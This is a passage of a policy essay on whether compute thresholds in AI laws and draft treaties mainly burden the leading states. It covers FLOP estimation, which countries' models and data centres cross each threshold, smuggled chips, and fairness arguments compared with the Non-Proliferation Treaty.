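# Whether compute thresholds make formally equal AI rules fall mainly on the leading states

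## Compute thresholds and two meanings of equal treatment

A compute threshold is the amount of computation used in training above which a legal rule applies to an AI model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 contained the first such threshold to take effect, and President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. By then the European Union had written a threshold into its AI Act. South Korea, California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws with thresholds, and several groups of researchers have drafted treaties based on them.

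The wording of these rules is nearly the same for everyone, but their effects differ because a training run of the size they describe takes thousands of specialized chips working together for weeks or months, and few countries have companies that own that many. Some writers think this ends an old double standard in which powerful states forbid others what they keep for themselves. Others think the rules penalize the leading states. A third group thinks the burden falls on countries without large computing clusters, through limits on the chips and models they can get.

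### How to estimate training compute

Developers and regulators measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s, which looks similar, measures speed in operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington University's law and technology journal, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has traveled. In that comparison, FLOP/s would be the car's speed.

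For a language model there is a simple estimate. The model consists of parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. It then works backward through the model to find how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much again, or four operations. Six operations per parameter per token gives the usual formula:

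training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's published figure.

One can check the result against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the speed each one sustains and the time they run. Meta used up to about 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining around 400 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 operations take a little under ten weeks. South Korea's draft guidelines of September 2025 allowed both approaches. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* lists theoretical estimates, statistical estimates and hardware logs among the accepted ways of measuring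 compute.

The formula covers only the main training run, and for models that send each token through just part of their parameters, only the active part should be counted. There is no agreed standard for what else to include. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that published estimates usually stop at the final pre-training run. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, counts everything meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's law also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practices tasks and learns from its scores. A developer whose main run stops at 9 × 10^25 FLOP can therefore cross a threshold of 10^26 without training a bigger model.

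Training compute is a practical basis for a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check it afterward, which they can't do with a model's dangerousness. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. But compute tracks risk only loosely, and the same article recommends using the threshold to select models for closer study.

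### Duty thresholds, ceilings and cluster thresholds

Laws with compute thresholds bind companies, while the draft treaties would bind governments. "A state above the line" can therefore mean either a state whose developers train models above the threshold or a government responsible for what happens on its territory.

A duty threshold permits training above the line but attaches obligations to it. A typical example is *California SB 53* (2025), reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation, which requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report when releasing it and to report serious safety incidents to California. If the developer and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in the previous year, it must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send California regular summaries of the risks from its internal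 use of the model. A rule like this does not affect a state whose companies are all below 10^26 until one of them crosses that line. The obligations in a treaty could be heavier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require approval and monitoring for every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and would place no obligations on runs below 10^22.

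A ceiling forbids training above a set amount of compute. A state whose developers already work at that scale would have to cancel its next model and find another use for the clusters built to train it. A state further behind would give up training runs it could not have done this year anyway, though it may have hoped to do them later. The burden on each state depends on how high the ceiling is. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the compute used to train some models that anyone can already download. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1, from China, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Their draft would leave existing models in use but stop new training at that scale.

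A cluster threshold limits how many AI chips an owner may keep together without monitoring. Treaty drafters add it because inspectors can count chips, but nobody can tell from outside a building how many operations the machines inside have performed. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100-equivalents, the computing power of 16 H100 chips. That much hardware cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep smaller sets of chips anywhere but would have to keep larger ones in a monitored facility, at first with inspectors on site.

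An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, and training runs typically achieve about 40 percent of that. At that rate, sixteen H100s would pass 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days but would need about five years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster could therefore evade the approval requirement fairly easily, but it would take a long time to break the ceiling. The limit that provides this safety margin also covers small users. A university laboratory with three ordinary eight-chip servers is already over it, even in a country that may never have trained a large model.

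### The thresholds in law and in treaty proposals

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold of the laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities". The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the most serious risks, report incidents and secure the model against theft. Developers can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can apply the same requirements to a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable.

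South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, and Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) puts its threshold at 10^26 FLOP or more of cumulative training compute. Risk criteria may also apply. The drafts of September 2025 combined them with the compute threshold, but Baker Botts' summary joins the two with "and" in one place and "or" in another. If "and" is correct, a model above the threshold could be exempt because it doesn't meet the risk criteria, whereas "or" could extend the rule to models below the threshold.

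New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions, including the 10^26 compute threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold. Neither law is in force yet. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* gives January 1, 2027 as the effective date of the New York definitions, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same date for Illinois. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

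The best comparison of the treaty proposals is in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how governments could enforce such agreements. Of the eight proposals it covers, four concentrate on verification and leave the threshold level open. The four that specify numerical thresholds, all from 2025, are the proposal by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre.

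| Law or proposal | Duty threshold (FLOP) | Ceiling (FLOP) | Limit on chips or speed | Status and further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | none | none | In force; developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can add models below the line |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | none | none | In force since January 22, 2026; drafts added risk criteria |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | none | none | In force since January 2026; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
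| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | none | none | Takes effect January 1, 2027; same revenue line |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | none | none | Takes effect January 1, 2027; same revenue line, yearly audits from 2028 |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | 10^24 | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents | Proposal; separate ceiling of 10^23 for training added to a finished model |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | none given | 10^25 | none given | Proposal |
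| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 | 10^27 | License above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 | Proposal; some later modifications also need a license |
| Aguirre | 10^25 | 10^27 | License above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 | Proposal |

Miotti et al. and Aguirre state their hardware limits as speeds. If each H100 performs 10^15 operations per second, their licensing thresholds correspond to about 100 and 1,000 H100s, respectively. The upper speed limits would slow anyone who tried to exceed the ceiling. A cluster running continuously at 10^20 FLOP/s reaches 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days, while one limited to 10^19 FLOP/s needs more than three years.

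A new model trained with the same compute as Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, would be subject to the EU's duties for the most capable models but to none in California. Miotti and colleagues would require a license for it, as would Aguirre, and the other two proposals would ban it. The ceilings alone differ by a factor of a thousand, so any claim about whom compute thresholds burden needs to specify the threshold. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would stop only the very largest projects, while one of 10^24 would also stop developers well behind the leaders.

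### Formal equality and equal burden

This debate mixes two meanings of equal treatment. A rule is formally equal if the same words bind every party, and it imposes an equal burden if complying is about equally hard for each of them in practice.

Suppose two countries fish the same sea, one with a fleet of factory trawlers and the other with small wooden boats. They sign a treaty banning fishing vessels longer than 60 meters. The rule is formally equal, but the burden is not, because the first country has to scrap its fleet and the second changes nothing. They could instead have agreed that each would cut its own catch by a tenth. The treaty would then treat them differently on paper, since each would have a different quota in tons, but each would give up the same share of its catch. Even the length limit might eventually burden the second country, if it had been saving up for trawlers.

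Like the length limit, compute thresholds specify a size without naming a country. The American state laws also apply regardless of where a developer is from. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets them as covering any developer whose models are available to people in those states, which includes practically every major developer in the world.

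The unequal burden is deliberate. California's legislature wrote in the act that it wanted to address the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also told a state agency to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend changes so that they continue to fit developers at the frontier. If the legislature adopts those changes, the duties will continue to fall on the leading developers.

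The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The companies subject to them have revenues above $500 million, so a first fine is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. Compliance also takes staff time and requires companies to disclose internal tests, but these burdens are small compared with a ceiling that stops the next model altogether. A fairness argument that is weak against California's reporting rules could therefore be strong against a treaty that halts training.

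These texts are not completely equal in form, either. California's and New York's definitions of catastrophic risk exclude harm from lawful activity of the federal government but make no such exception for other governments. New York also exempts academic research at universities in New York State, but not at universities elsewhere. These are minor exceptions in laws about reporting, and the treaty by Scher and colleagues has a larger one. Although its ceiling would bind all parties alike, the Executive Council governing the agreement would initially consist of the United States and China. Other states could join the council later, but until then only those two would have a say over the rule.

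The charge of a double standard comes from nuclear arms control. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from having them. In return, the others get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. Critics have long objected that the five kept their weapons and never fulfilled their side of the bargain.

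On paper, a compute threshold gives no country a permanent right to train above it, and the countries with the largest training runs reach it first. But those countries may have finished their most powerful models before a ceiling applies, may have the most influence over where it is set, and may decide who else can buy the chips. It is therefore unclear whether placing the duties on the strongest countries answers the charge of a double standard or shifts the unequal treatment to another part of the agreement.

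## Which states are above the thresholds today

By mid-2025, the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly announced models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the EU's duties for the most capable models begin. American developers made 26 of them, Chinese developers four, French developers two and a Saudi developer one. Six of the American models came from Google, whose DeepMind laboratory is based in London, so those six could be counted as partly British.

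Only two of the 33 models were above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the South Korean and American state laws, and both came from American companies. The estimates were 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 and 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, though Epoch AI marked the Claude figure as speculative.

That count is now about a year and a half old, and it was uncertain even then. Four of the seven models from outside the United States had estimates of only 1.1 or 1.2 × 10^25. Saudi Arabia was on the list only because of Metabrain, a model from the oil company Aramco. If Metabrain's true compute was 10 percent below the estimate, no Saudi developer was above the threshold. Epoch AI also believed that 22 other models were under 10^25 but could not rule out that they were above it.

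### How to estimate compute that developers keep secret

Some developers publish enough information to calculate a model's training compute directly. Otherwise, it can sometimes be estimated from indirect evidence. For example, Epoch AI estimated the compute used to train Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, using the known training cost and a chip rental company's prices.

When a developer discloses nothing useful, Epoch infers a model's compute from its test scores. It takes models whose compute is known and plots their scores on a standard test against their compute. The points roughly follow an S-shaped curve that flattens near the top score. Epoch then finds the developer's model on the curve by its score and reads off the corresponding compute. It repeats this for every test with a published score and takes the median of the estimates.

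Training methods keep improving, so a new model needs less compute than an old one to reach the same score. A curve fitted to old models would therefore overestimate the compute used to train new ones. To limit this error, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

It tested the method by hiding the true compute of each known model in turn and estimating it from the others. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range from 1.1 to 5.0. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10^25. A regulator who relied on test scores would have wrongly put that model above the EU's threshold.

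An error of this size hardly matters when judging whether a country's developers are nearer 10^24 or 10^26, which are a hundredfold apart, but it matters a great deal close to a threshold. A score-based estimate between about 4.5 × 10^24 and 2.2 × 10^25 is within the average error of the EU's threshold, so it can't show which side a model is on.

The method also fails for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Part of their score comes from compute used after training, so the score is a poor guide to training compute. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are on the 2025 list without a training compute estimate. Epoch AI included them because they were probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, and because OpenAI had enough chips for a training run of that size. Eight of the 33 models, all American, have no estimate.

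### What is known about newer models

A more recent table from Epoch AI, with releases up to June 2026, gives estimates above 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 (5 × 10^26), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (3.8 × 10^26) and Grok 3 (3.5 × 10^26). The models known to be above that line are still all American, but the list is partly different. Claude Opus 4 no longer has an estimate. The estimate for GPT-4.5 rose about sixfold from 6.4 × 10^25 in the 2025 list, and the revision alone moves the model across the threshold of California's law.

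Most of the leading models of 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, have no compute estimate. The number of American models above 10^26 is therefore a minimum and could be far too low, since Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above that line by the start of 2027. Epoch can only count publicly known models. California's law also has duties concerning models that a developer uses internally, so a company could have obligations for a model that appears in no database.

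Some new American flagship models may be below 10^26. Epoch AI puts GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 6.6 × 10^25, well under GPT-4.5, though it labels the figure speculative. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, developers were short of chips at the time and had found cheaper ways to improve their models than a larger initial training run, such as training them to reason. The article also says this later training was becoming comparable in cost to the initial run. California counts both toward its threshold, so an estimate that missed some of the later training could wrongly place a model below it.

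No model with a published estimate has reached 10^27 FLOP, where Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre would set their ceilings. According to Epoch AI's summary of its findings, the largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about half that amount. A ceiling at 10^27 would have stopped none of the models with estimates, American or Chinese, and would affect only future training runs.

Chinese developers are mostly just below the EU's threshold. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, is above it, on a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, is at 9.7 × 10^24, and about 3 percent more compute would put it over. Kimi K2.5 from Moonshot, GLM-4.7 from Z.ai, DeepSeek-V3.2, and an earlier Qwen model are all between 4 and 6 × 10^24 in Epoch AI's table. On the published figures, a threshold of 10^26 would cover none of these companies, and one of 10^24 would cover all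 of them.

A model below a threshold can still be close to the leading models in ability. On the institute's combined index of test results, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 149.7 and GPT-5 scores 150.0. DeepSeek's model came out eight months later, and its estimated compute was about a seventh of GPT-5's.

In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* (August 2026), Poleg added up the training compute of the notable models in Epoch's database and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. The total leaves out models without a numerical estimate, which include most of the newest American ones. Including those would probably raise the American share.

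### Where the chips are

Counts of finished models show only which states have already crossed a threshold, so identifying those that could cross one next requires data on chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs records and domestic production figures suggest that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The Chinese figure includes chips that China makes itself. All other countries combined have less than a fifth.

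An earlier estimate, based on known clusters, was similar. In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the clusters Epoch AI tracked, and China had 15 percent. Germany, Japan and France, once strong in scientific supercomputers, had marginal shares. The two estimates use different methods, so the change from 15 to 10 percent doesn't necessarily mean that China's share fell.

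The gap between single sites is wider than the gap between national totals. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated computing power of 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the roughly 1.1 million at Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that serves xAI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* used satellite images to identify which buildings had working cooling equipment, estimated how much power that equipment could support, and combined the result with company disclosures about the chips inside.

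Horinger also needs more electricity than Colossus 2 for the same amount of computing. It has 170 megawatts for its computing equipment, while Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists 946 for Colossus 2. Horinger therefore has 18 percent of Colossus 2's power but only 7 percent of its computing capacity. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger Chinese center, also in Inner Mongolia and possibly used by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. It has an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, about a ninth of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

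By a rough estimate, all three sites are big enough for a run above 10^26 FLOP. Assuming 4 × 10^14 operations per second for each H100-equivalent, Colossus 2 would pass 10^26 in under three days. Horinger would take about five weeks and the VNET site about three and a half, if each site were used for nothing else and Huawei's chips ran as efficiently as Nvidia's. The estimate is rough because Epoch bases its H100-equivalents on lower-precision calculations than developers have usually used for training.

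So China probably has the hardware to train above 10^26 on its own soil, but this is a recent change. Until May 2026 Horinger had just 19,000 H100-equivalents, and the same run would have taken five months. Such a run would also take up chips that companies need to serve customers and run experiments. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) points out that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two well-known Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai), combined.

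These single-site figures are incomplete. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, they covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute in September 2026. China is especially hard to observe. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch's cluster data for its own comparison, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and information on Chinese infrastructure is scarce.

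#### Owners and smuggled chips

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to figures in Epoch AI's overview. This is almost the same as the 72 percent located in the United States, but that figure measures location rather than ownership. American companies own data centers abroad, and other firms own some of the chips in the United States.

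Counting chips by owner does not show who trains a model either. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's leading developers, rent nearly all the chips they use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits those chips to the cloud companies that rent them out. Chips that a Chinese company rents in another country likewise add nothing to China's share, whether counted by location or by owner.

The Chinese figure is even harder to estimate because the ownership data leave out chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these chips came to about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of all the AI compute in China and roughly what xAI had at the time.

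The researchers reached this estimate using two methods. First, they added up the diverted chips in indictments and press investigations, close to 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled the total up for undetected shipments, which gave an estimate of 530,000. Second, they estimated sales inside China from the number of dealers and the size of their orders, which gave 700,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate, which the researchers thought could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

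Counting smuggled chips raises China's share substantially. Chips that China bought legally or made itself amounted to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is between 5 and 6 percent of a world total of around 22 million, a figure inferred from the study's percentages. Adding the middle estimate for smuggled chips brings the share to between 8 and 9 percent, and adding the highest brings it to about 13 percent. Some of this traffic appears in customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. A count based on trade data can therefore give China a higher share than one based on chipmakers' sales.

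These corrections don't change the order. Even with the highest estimate for smuggling, China has a small fraction of the American total, and every other country has less than China or depends on data centers that foreign companies own. But the corrections matter for a treaty with a limit on clusters, because a government that declared only its legally acquired chips could leave out a third of what it had.

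### Who is caught at each threshold

There is no reliable count of countries above 10^24 FLOP, but there are at least four. The United States, China, France and Saudi Arabia each had a model estimated at more than ten times that amount. A rule at this level also covers models that their developers sell as small, such as Mistral's Small 3, at 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

The number of states with models above 10^23, a level at which training costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, gives an upper bound on the number above 10^24. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025, updated August 2026) lists developers of such models in 19 states and Hong Kong. Besides the four states already mentioned, they include Britain, Bulgaria, Canada, Finland, Germany, Israel, Japan, Russia, Singapore, South Korea, Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates. A model with authors in several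 countries counts for each of them, so a state may be listed because of one joint project. Secret models may be missing. The number of states above 10^24 is probably between four and 19. All 19 would need approval for a run at 10^23 under the treaty by Scher and colleagues, which monitors training from 10^22.

The cluster threshold in the same treaty, 16 H100-equivalents, covers smaller organizations. Hospital groups, medium-sized companies and many universities can afford the $500,000 of chips needed to reach it. One dealer in smuggled chips told the *New York Times* that customers ordered 200 or 300 at a time, more than ten times the limit. Colossus 2 is almost 70,000 times the limit and Horinger about 5,000 times, so the limit does not separate the leading states from each other or from the followers.

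| Threshold | Where it appears | States caught, by home of the developer or location of the chips | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | Laws of South Korea, California, New York and Illinois | The United States alone, on published estimates | Most 2026 models have no estimate, and China has sites large enough for such a run |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act; ceiling of Al Ramiah and colleagues; licensing in Miotti and colleagues and in Aguirre | Both leading states and France; Saudi Arabia on one borderline estimate | Several models from outside the United States are within the estimation error |
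| 10^24 FLOP | Ceiling of Scher and colleagues | Both leading states, with nearly all of China's best-known developers; France, Saudi Arabia and perhaps several other followers | No full count by country |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Monitoring in Scher and colleagues | Most states with research universities, cloud companies or firms that run their own AI | Public databases concentrate on large sites |

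For China, the biggest change comes when the ceiling drops from 10^26 to 10^24. At 10^26, the rule for now affects only American companies. At 10^24, it would stop Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and every major American developer from training another model of the size they already release. The ceiling hardly matters to most follower states at either level, but the limit on chips does affect them.

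### Developer, host and market

The counts so far assign each model to its developer's home country. A rule can also apply based on where the computing cluster is located or where the developer sells the model, which changes which states are above the threshold.

Suppose an American cloud company owns a data center in the United Arab Emirates with 100,000 H100-equivalents. It rents the whole site to a San Francisco developer, which trains a model there for two months using 2 × 10^26 FLOP and then sells it in Europe. Epoch AI would list the model as American, and a treaty that made each government responsible for its own developers would make the United States responsible for this one. The Emirates would be below the threshold, even though all the training took place there.

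If the treaty applied to the cluster, the Emirates would have to admit inspectors, keep records of the chips and, under a ceiling of 10^24, stop the run, even though they have no developer of their own anywhere near 10^26. In exchange, they would have some control over the project, which they lack if the rule follows the developer. If the treaty instead applied to the owner of the chips, the duty would go back to the United States. Since five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, such a rule would reach much further than one limited to American soil.

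The EU's AI Act as amended in July 2026, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the market in the Union, whether they are established there or in a third country. The San Francisco developer would thus have the same duties if it had trained the model in Ohio, but that provision would not apply to it if it did not offer the model in the Union. Crowell & Moring reads the American state laws as working in a similar way.

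Rules of this kind fall mostly on foreign developers when the market is large and the local industry is small. Only two of the 33 models on the 2025 list, both from Mistral, came from a developer in the EU. If all 33 had been on sale there under the Act, the other 31 would have come from outside the EU.

If a Chinese developer rented the data center instead, the owner would still be American and the host would still be the Emirates, but the model would be Chinese. Epoch AI notes in its work on smuggling that American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to use computing power outside China, with restrictions on certain uses and customers. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of American chip rules, the researcher Lennart Heim pointed out that a chip, unlike a missile, is useful to someone who only has a connection to it. Limits on clusters inside China would not affect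 this run. A treaty that held Beijing responsible for its developers would cover it, but Beijing would have to know what its companies were doing on rented machines in another country, and the other parties would need the Emirates' help to check.

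## The view that thresholds end the double standard

The Non-Proliferation Treaty counts a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. India first tested one in 1974, so it could join only as a country without nuclear weapons, and it has stayed out. Members without nuclear weapons must open their civilian nuclear plants to inspectors. The five nuclear-weapon states don't have to, although each has volunteered some of its civilian sites for inspection.

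A compute threshold applies the same rules to a country whenever it crosses the line. Inspectors would start with the countries that train the largest models, and a country that trains nothing of that size would have nothing for them to inspect. If it later builds the clusters and crosses the threshold, it takes on the same duties as the others and gets the same permission to train. On this view, thresholds end the double standard because a country's burden depends on its ability to do harm, so the strongest countries bear it first.

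### Why the burden would follow capability

Most defenders of thresholds write about safety rather than fairness, but the main premise of the fairness argument comes from them. They hold that larger training runs produce more capable models, which can do more harm. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that the largest runs can produce unexpected abilities. Early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, could barely add, subtract or multiply. Performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP and kept improving with scale. If dangerous abilities can appear in the same way, whoever trains the largest model will encounter them first, which is a reason to check the largest models first.

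Some researchers think these jumps come from the way the tests are scored. Suppose a sum with a five-digit answer counts as right only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time would solve about 3 percent of the sums, and one that gets each digit right 90 percent of the time would solve 59 percent, so steady improvement looks like a leap. The article replies that all-or-nothing results are often what matters, as with self-driving car crashes. But it treats a threshold only as a first filter, and the filter can miss a capable model. A threshold set between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5, whose test scores are nearly equal, would have put duties on only the American model.

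Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose what they call a conditional treaty, based on a compute threshold. Public AI safety institutes would test each model above the threshold during its development, with access to its inner workings, and auditors would examine the developer's security and risk management. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the government responsible would have to make the developer pause. Models below the threshold would not need these audits.

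Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, go further with their ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. They acknowledge that the agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", which they list among its drawbacks. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up if the United States paused alone.

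They would give up this lead because they believe that a superintelligent AI built anywhere could kill everyone, including the citizens of the country that built it. If they are right, a treaty that exempted the strongest states would be useless. They also point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty deals with weapons that some states already had, whereas their agreement would keep superintelligence from existing, so there would be no owners to exempt.

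Countries below the threshold would still have obligations under both treaties. Scholefield and colleagues want cloud companies to check who their customers are and report how much computing each one uses, which would affect any member country with a cloud industry. Scher and colleagues would have every member restrict research into better AI methods and put its larger chip clusters under monitoring. They would also place export controls on countries that don't join.

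How many countries have no obligations also depends on where the threshold is set. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, regulation starts at thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. A single H100 chip can perform 10^21 operations in about a month, so the lowest threshold would cover a graduate student with one H100.

The argument works only if any state may train models above the compute threshold, subject to duties, because a ban would give newcomers no terms on which to do so. The leading states must also join, have no exempt project of their own, and share the decision about where to set the threshold with other states.

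### Duties above the line, or a ban

The conditional treaty lets developers train above its threshold, but how freely depends on whether a model's risk must be shown to be acceptable or unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues want the institutes to "be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, yet they require a pause only if an institute determines that it does. Many models could fall between these two standards because testing is too immature to establish either. Britain's AI Security Institute has stated that its evaluations can't certify a system as safe.

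The duty threshold will work much like a ceiling if developers must pause when a model's safety is in doubt. Otherwise, the leading developers will carry on after some delay and paperwork. Researchers disagree about whether doubt should lead to a pause. Luca Righetti, whose work the review discusses, assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and wants tests convincing enough to do that. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would require the developer to provide evidence that the model is safe.

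The treaty also leaves much of the inspecting to the leading states themselves. The most thorough tests require access to a model's internal workings and inspectors with security clearances. Scholefield and colleagues report that an institute may be able to run such tests only on models developed in its own jurisdiction, so the others would have to accept its results. The United States would then be the first state inspected, but its own institute would run these tests. China had no official national institute when they wrote, though other researchers had identified five Chinese organizations that together did similar work. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states.

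Scher and colleagues would allow training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only under certain conditions. Suppose a Canadian company plans a run of 10^23 FLOP. Canada must report it in advance to the agreement's technical body, including all the training code and data and an estimate of the compute. An American and a Chinese inspector then come to the data center, and the run can start only if both approve it in writing. Either can demand changes, and the company may use only training methods from an approved list. A company in San Francisco would go through the same procedure, but one of the two inspectors would represent its own government.

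The draft has no general procedure for getting permission to train models above 10^24 FLOP. A country that became able to train at that scale would face the same ban as everyone else. The rule would be formally equal, but the newcomer could not train the kind of model that the leaders had trained before the agreement and would still be using.

### Exemptions for a joint laboratory and for the military

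Several writers would ban large training runs by everyone except one international laboratory. In 2023 Miotti and Wasil proposed a "Multinational AGI Consortium" as the only body allowed to train above 10^24 FLOP. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) Tolga Bilge's draft treaty reserves training above 10^23 FLOP for a "Joint AI Safety Laboratory" but also sets a limit of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP that even the laboratory may not exceed.

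Whether such an exemption brings back the double standard depends on who runs the laboratory and who can use its models. If all members shared control and access, no single state would be privileged. But the laboratory would need an enormous number of chips, and almost three-quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. The host country would have inspectors, engineers and soldiers close to the most powerful model in the world, and the other members would have to trust the host not to take the model for itself.

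The exemption is also hard to defend on safety grounds. If models above the ceiling are too dangerous because nobody knows how to control them, an international staff can't control them either. If they are safe enough for the laboratory, other governments will ask why they can't build such models under the same precautions. Scholefield and colleagues reject an exemption for an international institute, which would face the same audits as a company under their treaty. Scher and colleagues allow no joint laboratory during the halt but mention a globally monitored project as one possible condition for ending the halt.

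Their draft leaves a different loophole, because the technical body may authorize runs above the ceiling for purposes such as medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety testing if its director-general considers them safe. Either the United States or China could veto an exemption that favored the other, but they could still agree on exemptions that suited both.

#### Military models

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A company that sells a general-purpose model to the public in Europe must meet the Act's requirements for that model even if an army also buys it. A model that a defense ministry trains for its own use and never puts on the market is outside the Act.

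This exclusion is formally equal because every country's armed forces can use it. In practice, it helps only those that can pay for a training run above 10^25 FLOP, mostly those of the leading states. The exclusion does limited damage in a law about products on the European market. In a treaty, the same exclusion would let a government take over a project that the treaty had stopped, call it military and continue, so the strongest states would again be free to do what they forbade others to do.

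Scholefield and colleagues write that their treaty would "ideally" cover both military and civilian models, in the public and private sectors. With "ideally," they concede that states may refuse. One of the proposals they review, by Robert Trager and colleagues, covers only civilian AI. Scher and colleagues make no military exception. Under their proposal, each member promises not to conduct runs above the ceiling or permit any on its territory. That satisfies the fairness argument on paper, but other members would need a way to find out what was happening inside an American or Chinese military data center.

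### Who can move the line

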